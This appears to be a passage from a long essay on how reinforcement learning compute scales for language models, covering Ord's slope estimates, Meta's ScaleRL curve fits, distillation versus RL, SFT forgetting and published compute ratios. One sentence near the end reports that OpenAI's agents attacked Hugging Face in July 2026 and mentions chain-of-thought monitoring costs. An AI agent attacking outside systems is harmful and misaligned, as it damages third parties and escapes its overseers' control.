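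When developers used little RL, scaling it up could still be worthwhile because it added relatively little to total training compute. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Ten times as much RL would have raised the total by about a third. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Judging by a chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Ord thinks xAI was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and he expected the other leading developers to follow soon.

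### Why the slope might be shallow

Ord linked RL's shallow slope to the small amount of information in its rewards. Commenting on the forum version, *How well does RL scale*, a reader objected that a constant inefficiency would only move RL's line to the right, without making it less steep. For the slope to be shallower, RL has to become less efficient as training continues, and the reader suggested longer rollouts and overfitting to a limited set of training problems as likely causes.

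Ord agreed that his explanation had the wrong shape, and worked out what longer rollouts would do. R1-Zero's rollouts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps, or roughly one token per step. If the cost of each step grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, the total cost of n steps grows as n². A developer who uses 100 times as much compute then gets only 10 times as many steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, then

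log n = log √C = ½ log C

and the slope against compute is half what it would be with rollouts of constant length. This is as large as the difference Ord measured between RL and inference, although he warned that the calculation relied on some big assumptions. It would not by itself explain his estimate for pretraining, which implies that RL's slope is a third as steep.

The reader expected better data to reduce the overfitting, and guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining. Ord's estimate implies three times as many. To match a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, RL compute would have to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 under the reader's guess, and 1,000,000 under Ord's estimate.

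Longer rollouts also make the two o1 charts harder to compare. If o1's answers got longer during RL, as R1-Zero's did, part of the rise in the RL chart came from more inference compute. RL would then improve answers of a fixed length even less than you would infer from the slope.

### What the charts leave out

Ord's evidence on training curves comes from one company, OpenAI, and one mathematics competition, because developers usually keep such curves secret. He argues that the pattern probably holds at other leading companies, since their models are about as good as OpenAI's. This is weak support, because companies could reach similar scores with very different amounts of RL.

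A comment on *o1: a technical primer* warns that the two axes probably cover very different amounts of compute. A company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but not answering one question. This difference doesn't affect Ord's ratio, because a factor of 100 is the same distance on either axis, but it means the slopes alone can't show which kind of compute is the better buy. That also depends on how much people use the finished model.

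Another reader of *How well does RL scale* objected that both lines come from the range where accuracy is still rising. Extra inference compute eventually stops helping, and RL may raise the level at which that happens. The reader asked whether xAI could take a version of Grok 4 with 10,000 times less RL, give it 100 times as much inference compute, and get the same performance. Ord's exchange rate implies that it could, but this seems unlikely for a model that has never learned to use a long chain of thought. The rate is more plausible over a limited range and for models that already reason well.

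Some skills may also require RL, however much compute goes into pretraining. One commenter argued that RL in specially built environments can teach things that a model can't learn from ordinary text. If so, developers might give most of their compute to RL, even if pretraining could improve everything else with less compute.

Ord answered the objection about Grok 4 by saying that RL does let models make good use of longer chains of thought, and that most of its benefit comes this way. He had tried to measure how much of the benefit does so in an essay published two and a half weeks before the one on slopes.

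### Longer thinking and better thinking

A reasoning model can outperform its predecessor because it writes more before answering or because it reasons better in the same number of tokens. To separate the two, Ord used test results from the research group Epoch AI for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that can run with different limits on its thinking. He assumed that Anthropic had built it from the previous version of Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6. (That version had already been through some post-training, so the comparison concerns only what Anthropic added later.)

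The method has three steps:

1. Plot the reasoning model's accuracy against the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes, and draw a line through the points.
2. Find the height of the line at the number of tokens the older model writes. The gap between the older model's score and the line is the gain from better reasoning at the same length.
3. Follow the line to the reasoning model's longest answers. The rest of the rise is the gain from longer thinking.

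On the hardest level of MATH, Sonnet 3.7 gained 34 points in all. The older model lay 6 points below the line, and chains of thought up to 30 times as long added the other 28. Longer thinking therefore accounted for 28/34, or 82%, of the gain. Ord did the same for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and for a mock version of AIME:

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
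|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The AIME split is probably too extreme, because accuracy can't fall below zero and a straight line fits badly near that limit. Ord found that RL's share was larger with an S-shaped curve, but still much less than half.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI earlier suggested an even split. They compared the older model with Sonnet 3.7 when its thinking mode was off, and credited the difference to RL. But even without thinking, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as many tokens as the older model. On MATH, a 28-point gain for a 30-fold increase in length is nearly 6 points per doubling. If Sonnet 3.7 without thinking lies on Ord's line, about half of its 12-point lead over the older model comes from longer answers.

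These figures depend on Sonnet 3.6 being the right starting point. If Anthropic also improved the model before RL, some of the 6 points came from that improvement, and RL's effect at a fixed length was even smaller.

The main difficulty is that the two gains are not independent, because RL made longer thinking useful. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues repeatedly inserted "Wait" to make a base model reconsider, its accuracy fell, so more tokens alone are not enough. Without longer answers, 28 of the 34 points would disappear, and without RL all 34 would, if the older Sonnet could have gained nothing from longer answers. These shares, 82% and 100%, add up to more than 100% for the same reason that RL's and pretraining's shares of R1-Zero's score did.

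Ord accepts that RL made the longer reasoning possible. His point is that users pay for that reasoning every time they use it. The 28 points need up to 30 times as many tokens each time, whereas the 6 points need no extra tokens after training. His split helps explain the cost of using a reasoning model, but it can't show how much of the ability came from RL.

The split may also change over time. Developers can generate long answers, keep the correct ones and train a model on them, which may give later models some of the benefit of long thinking with less compute per question.

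### A curve with a ceiling

Ord worked from other people's charts. Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, ran their own experiments to test how well early results predict later ones. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, and their longest run took 100,000, about six times as many as ProRL.

Most of their runs used a model with 8 billion weights that had already been through SFT. They trained it on about 52,000 mathematics problems, which it went through repeatedly, and held back another 1,000 for testing. After every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve to its average accuracy:

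R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting accuracy, and A is the ceiling the model approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point.

For the longest run, the fit gave a ceiling of 64.5% and a B of 1.7. With that B, the model makes about 2% of its total gain by a tenth of C_mid, 50% by C_mid, 76% by twice C_mid and 98% by ten times C_mid, so nearly all the improvement happens within a 100-fold range of compute.

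o1 and o3 together kept improving over a 10,000-fold range. The two results needn't conflict, because the formula applies to one model trained on one set of problems. OpenAI may have changed its methods or added harder problems between o1 and o3, and each change could begin a new curve with a higher ceiling. A developer's long-run returns would then depend on how often it can find such changes, which a curve fitted to a single run can't predict.

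### Which choices raise the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues varied the training method to see whether each choice changed the ceiling or only how quickly the model approached it:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
| Newer update rules (GSPO or CISPO) in place of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
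| Larger batches of problems | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Writing rollouts and updating weights at the same time | Similar ceiling, reached with less compute |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little difference |
| 8 to 32 attempts per problem, with the batch size fixed | Little difference |

The effect of arithmetic precision is an example of the sensitivity to rounding that Millidge described. One program generates the rollouts and another calculates the updates, and they round numbers differently. The algorithm scales its updates by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities for each token, so the rounding differences distort the updates.

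Model size also mattered. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token, needed a sixth of the RL compute to outperform the 8-billion-weight model. This agrees with the chess experiments, in which better pretrained models gained more from RL.

Brief tests of some of these choices can mislead a developer, because longer responses and larger batches give worse results early in training and better results later. Limiting the length of rollouts to remedy Ord's shallow slope gives more training steps for the same compute, but may therefore lower the performance the model can reach.

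The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions now reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Going back to DAPO's update rule, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed the ceiling. The more precise arithmetic also made little difference to the smaller model, although it still helped Scout. The ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, and a choice that raises it in one recipe may not affect it in another.

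### How far ahead the curves can predict

Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the accuracy over the next 50,000. For Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same part of the longest run, it put the accuracy ceiling at 100%, but leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered that estimate to 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times.

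This is useful to a developer who wants to compare recipes without running each one to the end. But doubling the compute is a small increase compared with the factors of 10,000 and 1,000,000 in Ord's estimates, and late in a run it isn't a very demanding test. If a model with a B of 1.7 has made 90% of its total gain by the halfway point, the formula predicts 97% at the end, which is a rise of less than 3 points if the total gain is 40.

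The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In the main runs, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose along with accuracy on the test set. In runs with small batches, however, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while test accuracy continued to rise, so a good prediction for one kind of problem does not guarantee progress on another.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with the simpler straight line that Ord and several 2026 studies used. Both accounted for more than 99% of the variation, on average, in the observed part of the training runs. In mathematics, their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit. Predictions for coding and planning varied more because the training was noisier.

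As with the chess law, a straight line approximates the middle of the curve, so the two formulas are hard to tell apart over a small range of compute. When B is 1.7, a line that matches the curve at C_mid predicts 79% of the total gain at twice that compute, while the curve predicts 76%. At four times C_mid, the line predicts an impossible 109% and the curve 91%. The paper notes that most RL runs end long before the curve levels off, so their data can't determine the ceiling. A straight line on a chart like o1's is therefore poor evidence of how much further RL can go.

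Performance may also depend on how compute is divided, not just on the total. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) kept the budget roughly fixed and varied how much went to generating rollouts, updating the model and scoring answers. They used models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights and trained only small LoRA adapters. With rewards from simple rules, the 3-billion-weight model earned the highest reward when about 72% of the compute went to updates. When a second model judged the reasoning steps, the best share for updates fell to about 44%, partly because the judge used some of the budget.

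The best split also depended on the test. With the second model as judge, the runs that earned the most reward in training did not score highest on GSM8K and MATH500. The best runs for the five reward systems scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on those benchmarks, which is too close to rank them on only 500 questions. But the results show that two RL runs with the same total compute can be quite different experiments, so a single curve of accuracy against compute may not describe both.

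## What supervised fine-tuning and distillation contribute

A developer can get much of the benefit of RL without running it, usually through distillation, in which a student model learns by SFT to imitate solutions written by a teacher model that was trained with RL. Judged by the student's training stages alone, its whole improvement comes from imitation, although RL helped produce the examples. Gains from SFT are therefore hard to attribute to either pretraining or RL alone, because SFT can transfer the effects of both from one model to another.

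### One base model, trained both ways

DeepSeek improved the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, once by RL and once by distillation. The RL version went through more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems, with 512 rollouts per step, or over 5 million in all. The distilled version had two or three passes of SFT on about 800,000 examples and no RL. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these results:

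| Benchmark | RL | SFT on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

A better RL method closes little of this gap. *DAPO* (2025) reports that its recipe reached 50% on AIME 2024 from the same base model in half as many steps, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The largest single improvement, from 42% to 50%, came from filtering out groups whose rollouts all get the same reward and sampling more problems to replace them.

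The teacher's size probably matters more. R1 has 671 billion weights, so its solutions reflect a much larger model's pretraining as well as its RL. R1-Zero, which started from the same large base model and had no SFT, scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 in the revised paper, 5 points higher than the distilled model. So RL alone could beat distillation if it started from a stronger base model.

DeepSeek concludes that distillation is the more economical way to improve a small model. But distillation requires a teacher model that is already trained, and DeepSeek thinks that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

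### Why imitation can reach further

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The mathematics solutions in DeepSeek's SFT data average about 6,100 tokens. At that length, the model would generate about 6 million tokens per success during RL, and the reward would apply to the whole solution at once. In distillation, a student model is trained directly on the successful solution, with each of its 6,100 tokens as a target.

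The student also doesn't need to be able to find the solution itself. If it would write an essential step only once in 10,000 attempts, only about 0.16% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain that step, but the teacher's example always contains it. The next-token loss is larger for less probable tokens, so SFT corrects the student most where it was least likely to write what the teacher wrote.

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives a formula that shows how RL differs. When the reward includes a penalty for drifting from the model's starting point, the best possible result of RL is

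π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r / β) / Z

Here π_ref is the model before RL, r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.2, the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one is multiplied by e⁵, or about 148. A success rate of 1% becomes 60%, but one in a million becomes only 0.015%, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero. The formula is exact only if the developer uses the penalty, which many RLVR recipes omit. Even without the penalty, RL can only reinforce answers that the model samples.

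Yue and colleagues found a matching difference in pass@k when they compared the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Math base model with an RL version and a version that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The RL version's lead over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts grew, but the distilled version stayed clearly ahead. They conclude, as Venhoff and colleagues did from their experiment on reasoning steps, that distillation can add reasoning patterns the student lacked.

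However, the comparison used a single distilled model and can't show that the new patterns came from RL. The teacher's base model might have solved the same problems within a thousand attempts. In that case, RL made those solutions common enough to collect, and distillation passed on something a larger model had learned in pretraining. Researchers could test this by sampling the large base model many times, keeping the correct solutions, and training a student on only those.

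### Whose contribution is it?

About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples contain reasoning. To make them, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each prompt from a version of R1 that had finished its first stage of RL, and kept only the correct ones. It also discarded chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 examples cover tasks such as writing and translation, and came largely from the pipeline for DeepSeek-V3.

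The RL that made this distillation possible took far more compute than creating the data to pass on its results. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero, 41,000 to train R1 and 5,000 to create the SFT data. It then used that data to fine-tune six student models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Even the smallest scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. A tally of compute by training stage would include no RL for any of the six.

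How much SFT contributes depends heavily on what the examples contain. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the post-trained version of the same Qwen model, on two large sets of examples of similar size. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 16.5% before this fine-tuning. It fell to 6.5% with 100,000 problems and worked solutions from NuminaMath, a collection of school and competition mathematics, and rose to 50.2% with 114,000 examples whose solutions came from R1. The two sets also contained different problems, so R1's reasoning may not account for all of the 44-point difference between the results.

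Byrnes counts such imitation as RL. This accounts for the RL that somebody had to run to get the examples, but it can also give RL the credit for the teacher's better pretraining. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining text also included many answers by OpenAI's models, so a full account would have to trace the text through several companies' training runs, and most of these companies don't publish the details.

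### Strong results from a thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues' LIMA had used 1,000 examples to teach a model how to answer people. In early 2025, two teams tried the same approach for competition mathematics, both starting from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Ye and colleagues used 817 examples, and their model, LIMO, scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used 1,000 examples, and their model scored 50.0% and 92.6% on the same tests. Their fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

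The small final sets were selected from much larger pools. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems, removed those that a 7-billion-weight model could solve in a few attempts, and then kept only problems on which even R1 often failed. They gathered solutions from people and from several models, including R1, and chose the best organised and most carefully checked. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini write the reasoning, and then selected for quality, difficulty and variety of subject.

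Choosing the examples carefully worked better than picking them at random. A model trained on a random 1,000 of the Gemini examples scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, while training on the chosen 1,000 gave 50.0% and training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so the last two scores differ by one problem. Ye and colleagues similarly found that training on 500 of R1's solutions to old AIME problems gave a score of 51.5%, 16 points higher than training on 500 of its solutions to easy problems.

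The examples didn't have to be right. An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the solutions in Muennighoff and colleagues' final set. They had allowed incorrect solutions because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues had already found that the examples didn't have to be right in their work with Countdown.

Muennighoff and colleagues also made their model think for longer. Whenever it was about to stop reasoning, their program blocked the stop and added "Wait", which raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7% before the gains levelled off. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues inserted the same word into a base model's answers, accuracy fell. A thousand examples may therefore be enough to teach a model to benefit from rechecking its reasoning, although the improvement amounts to two problems out of 30.

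Ye and colleagues take their result as evidence that reasoning ability is already latent in the pretrained model. They describe RL as a resource-intensive search for solutions that bring it out, and their own method as a direct way to write such solutions. But R1 supplied some of the solutions they chose from, and Muennighoff and colleagues took all of theirs from a reasoning model. These experiments show that a student model needs few examples if they are good, but not that people could have written equally good ones without a reasoning model's help.

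### What earlier training has to supply

A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the student must have learned it before. Muennighoff and colleagues say this, and Ye and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of weights as the newer Qwen, but its pretraining data had less high-quality mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, against 57.1% for the newer model, and 60.4% on MATH500, against 94.8%. Alibaba had already post-trained both models, which may explain part of the gap.

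RL seems to need the same preparation. Early in the project, DeepSeek applied RL to general models with 7 and 16 billion weights and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models' answers grew longer but became repetitive. DeepSeek attributes this to the models' limited capacity, yet RL worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model of similar size that specialises in mathematics. After RL, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for its ordinary post-trained version. Size therefore can't be the whole explanation, though DeepSeek did not design these runs as a controlled comparison.

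DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math because it was released in August 2024, before the first reasoning model, o1, so its training text could not have included reasoning copied from such models. The result is therefore good evidence that RL can improve reasoning without hidden distillation. AIME 2025 is the more convincing of the two tests because its problems didn't exist when Qwen2-Math was released.

Developers often add the necessary mathematics in mid-training, which helps explain why a fairly small amount of mid-training can change a model so much. The mid-training text for Olmo 3 and the extra text that let Gandhi and colleagues' Llama match Qwen both included worked reasoning. That reasoning could have gone into an SFT set instead, since the two stages minimise the same loss. If a developer moves 100,000 solutions from the SFT data to the mid-training mix, the resulting abilities are credited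 to the base model instead of post-training, even though the model is trained on much the same text.

### Generalisation and forgetting

Distillation may have a disadvantage that a mathematics score doesn't show. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models on one version of a task and tested them on another with slightly different rules. One of the two tasks Lambert describes is a card game in which the model has to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For a king, an 8 and two 3s, 10 + 8 + 3 + 3 is a correct answer in training. In the test, that sum comes to 27, so the model needs a different answer, such as (13 + 3 − 8) × 3.

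In the other task, the model finds a route through pictures of streets. It was trained to give directions such as north and east, then tested on giving left and right instead. RL raised accuracy on this test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. Lambert says that SFT destroyed spatial reasoning the model already had. A score that low could also mean that the model kept answering in compass directions. That would be a serious failure, but perhaps an easier one to repair.

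Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation for the related problem of forgetting, when training on a new task makes a model worse at old ones. They found that they could predict it from how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) · log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

π₀ is the model before training and π the model afterwards, and the sum runs over possible answers y. This measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Among the many ways of doing a new task well, RL tends to find one that is close to what the model did before.

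For example, suppose a model solves a kind of problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. RL might raise both rates in proportion, to 67.5% and 22.5%. SFT on a textbook that uses only method B might change them to 1% and 89%. Both trained models succeed 90% of the time, but the KL divergence between the original model and the trained one is 0.75 after RL and 1.88 after SFT.

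Lambert thinks a language model's behaviour has many peaks, and that RL can reshape the one for a new task without moving the rest. This is his reply to the argument that SFT should cause less forgetting than RL, which he thinks wrongly treats the behaviour as a single peak. The argument is that SFT's loss penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything in the training data, which encourages it to cover every kind of answer there, while RL can concentrate on a few answers that score well.

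According to Lambert's summary of *RL's Razor*, RL forgets less than SFT entirely because it trains on the model's own samples, and learning from failed attempts has no noticeable effect. SFT on a model's own correct answers should therefore also cause little forgetting. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise cited training on the model's own samples as the reason RL leaves most weights unchanged. This explanation implies a trade-off for distillation, since text unlike anything the student would write can teach it something new but also makes it forget more of what it could already do.

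Staying close to the original model may not explain why RL does better on the new task itself. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that, under ideal conditions, learning directly from a fixed set of preferences should work as well as learning through a reward model. Its summarisation experiment trained a 2.8-billion-weight model, keeping the training loss and settings the same. GPT-4o preferred the model's summaries to human ones 54.9% of the time after the direct method and 60.8% after training on the model's own samples. The paper also gives evidence that staying closer to the starting model was not the only cause of this difference.

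Nor does SFT always generalise badly. Ye and colleagues tested their models outside the competition mathematics they had trained on:

| Benchmark | Before SFT | NuminaMath (100,000) | R1's solutions (114,000) | LIMO (817) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics in Chinese | 56.7 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 76.2 |
| Minerva (science and mathematics) | 41.2 | 24.6 | 41.1 | 44.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.0 | 25.8 | 42.9 | 66.7 |

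Results from the two large sets fit the claim that SFT damages other abilities, since even R1's solutions lowered all three scores (Minerva by only 0.1 points). LIMO's 817 examples raised all three, although none was in Chinese. The scoring may have helped LIMO slightly, because when its output ended in repetition, the researchers picked out its most likely answer. *RL's Razor* would suggest that a short run on few examples changes a model less. But Muennighoff and colleagues' model scored about the same on GPQA Diamond after 59,000 examples (58.1%) as after 1,000 (57.6%), so the number of examples can't be the only cause. Their set included questions from many sciences, which probably protected that score. "SFT memorizes" is therefore too broad, because the result depends on which text the model imitates and how much that text differs from what the model would write itself.

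### Examples written by experts

Distillation can't supply the first good examples in a field. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, much of it from paid experts. He cites job listings at Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply such data, for specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic reviews of company mergers, and consultants to write market research. He says each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning.

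Patel sees RL as another way to make data. A developer uses compute to generate attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model learns to predict them much as it learns to predict text from the internet. This works only if the model already has some chance of success, so he thinks developers need expert examples in every field before RL can begin.

Patel's description fits DeepSeek's pipeline well, since R1's RL produced 600,000 examples for training other models. But it leaves out that GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, which simply imitating correct ones doesn't do. His claim that RL needs expert examples first is also too strong for mathematics, where R1-Zero worked without an SFT stage, though its base model had been trained on plenty of mathematical reasoning. The claim is more plausible for office work, because there is much less public text about tasks such as how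 a lawyer reviews a merger.

Patel also notes that a person hears and reads about 200 million words or tokens by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. Larger models learn more from each token, but he calculates from the Chinchilla scaling laws that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss. He argues that if models had become much better at learning from little data, developers would not need to buy so many examples for each new skill. These purchases are good evidence that expert data is useful, but we can't tell from them how much of a model's ability comes from that data, because the same companies also spend heavily on RL.

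Patel finally cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can train on answers collected through a model's public interface, but they can't collect its developer's training tricks that way. He infers that data must be driving most of the progress, because otherwise catching up would be harder. The short lag is only modest support for his view, since published research and engineers who change jobs could also spread those tricks. If distillation does explain much of the short lag, the abilities of a competitor's model are a poor guide to what its own RL achieved, because some of them came from another company's RL.

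## What the leading developers' models show

Leading companies train with far more compute than most published experiments use, so their models should be the best evidence of what RL can do. But their results are harder to interpret, because a company usually changes several things between releases and explains few of them. Outsiders have some information about how much compute each training stage used, and the scores of successive models, some of which share a base model.

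### What DeepSeek has published

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives unusually detailed figures for training compute. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million GPU-hours, preparing the model for longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to about $5.6 million, of which only $10,000 was for post-training.

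That $10,000 understates RL's contribution to V3, because DeepSeek distilled reasoning from its R1 series into V3 during post-training. Training R1-Zero and R1 and creating their SFT data took 147,000 GPU-hours in all, about 5% of the GPU-hours used to train V3's base model.

A year later, post-training compute had grown relative to pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training compute budget of more than 10% of that used for pretraining, and says open models are weak at hard tasks partly because they get too little compute at this stage. If the 10% refers to V3's original pretraining, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, about 50 times what V3's post-training used. DeepSeek trained specialist models in six fields with large-scale RL, used them to generate examples for the final model to imitate, and then also applied RL to the final model. For tasks with tools, it generated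 over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two new models but doesn't break down their training compute by stage. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion. By the common estimate that training takes six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, V4-Pro's pretraining used about three times as much compute as V3's, and V4-Flash's used about three quarters as much as V3's.

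The V4 models also show how blurred the stages have become. DeepSeek again trained specialists by SFT and GRPO, but it replaced the final model's RL stage with on-policy distillation. In this method the student writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards those of a specialist teacher:

loss = Σ wᵢ · KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher i)

where wᵢ is the weight given to teacher i. The student therefore gets a target for every token in its vocabulary at every position, far more information than one mark per rollout.

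A version that needs less compute uses only the token the student wrote. The advantage in its RL update is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. If the student gave the token 19 a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +1.10. DeepSeek avoided this version because its updates are noisy and often make training unstable. But both versions have the same goal, and this one runs on RL software. As with the models distilled from R1, a tally by training stage could leave out the RL used to train V4's more than ten teachers.

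### Estimates for other companies

For closed models, most of the available figures come from outsiders. In June 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, said developers generally spent little on RL compared with pretraining. xAI launched Grok 4 the next month, with the chart that Ord interpreted as showing equal compute for RL and pretraining. Even in January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimated that post-training used about 5% as much compute as pretraining for Alibaba's Qwen, and probably less than that for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. They thought Google had raised the share for Gemini 3, but not to its competitors' level.

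The highest ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, reports Cursor's statement that RL for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining its base model.

| Model | Date of figure | Post-training compute as a share of pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | Developer's GPU-hours |
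| DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero | 2025 | 5% | Developer's GPU-hours |
| Grok 4 (RL only) | July 2025 | About 100% | Ord's reading of xAI's chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% | Developer's statement |
| Qwen | January 2026 | About 5% | Analysts' estimate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2026 | Probably under 5% | Analysts' estimate |
| Composer 1.5 | May 2026 | Over 100% | Developer's statement, second-hand |

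The ratios are only roughly comparable, because some use GPU-hours or cost and others use an unspecified measure of compute. They also depend on how much pretraining was done, so a company that starts from a small base model can exceed 100% with an amount of RL that would be tiny compared with Grok 4's pretraining.

SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training takes 55% of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, but this is a share of all the companies' computing, not just final training runs. Epoch AI finds that final training runs are a small share of spending on research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, so much of the 55% may go to experiments and abandoned runs.

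Lambert lists other factors that raise RL's compute without necessarily teaching a model more. Many environments need a second language model to grade the attempts. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring chains of thought added about 20% to the inference compute it monitored. Rollouts have also become very long. In one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median rollout lasted 7 minutes for mathematics and science but 93 minutes for software engineering, with 249 turns of using tools and reading the results. Some of that time is probably spent waiting for programs to finish, but moving from mathematics to software can clearly multiply the compute needed for each reward.

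Scale AI sells training data and RL environments. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, who runs its products for RL environments, said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Rane has a commercial interest in saying so. The figure also covers only one supplier's orders, and that supplier's customers had changed. Kourabi and Patel report that several AI companies mostly stopped using Scale after its deal with Meta. Developers get most of their pretraining text elsewhere, so a shift in Scale's work from written examples to environments wouldn't show how they divide their compute between pretraining and RL. Rane was less promotional about the results, saying that RL generalises to some extent but has "fundamental limitations".

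### Why GPT-5 used less pretraining

GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in the AI newsletter Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* If OpenAI had continued the pattern of its earlier GPT models, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining. Many people had found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

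You also points to a shortage of chips. He estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have used around half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those GPUs to serve users and run experiments. Meanwhile, researchers had found ways to get more performance from the same amount of compute.

This makes GPT-5 weak evidence that pretraining had stopped working. A company short of chips will choose whichever stage offers the best return at the time, and RL was still small enough to scale up with little compute. Epoch AI's researchers expected OpenAI to return to larger pretraining runs with GPT-6.

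### Pope's estimate from serving costs

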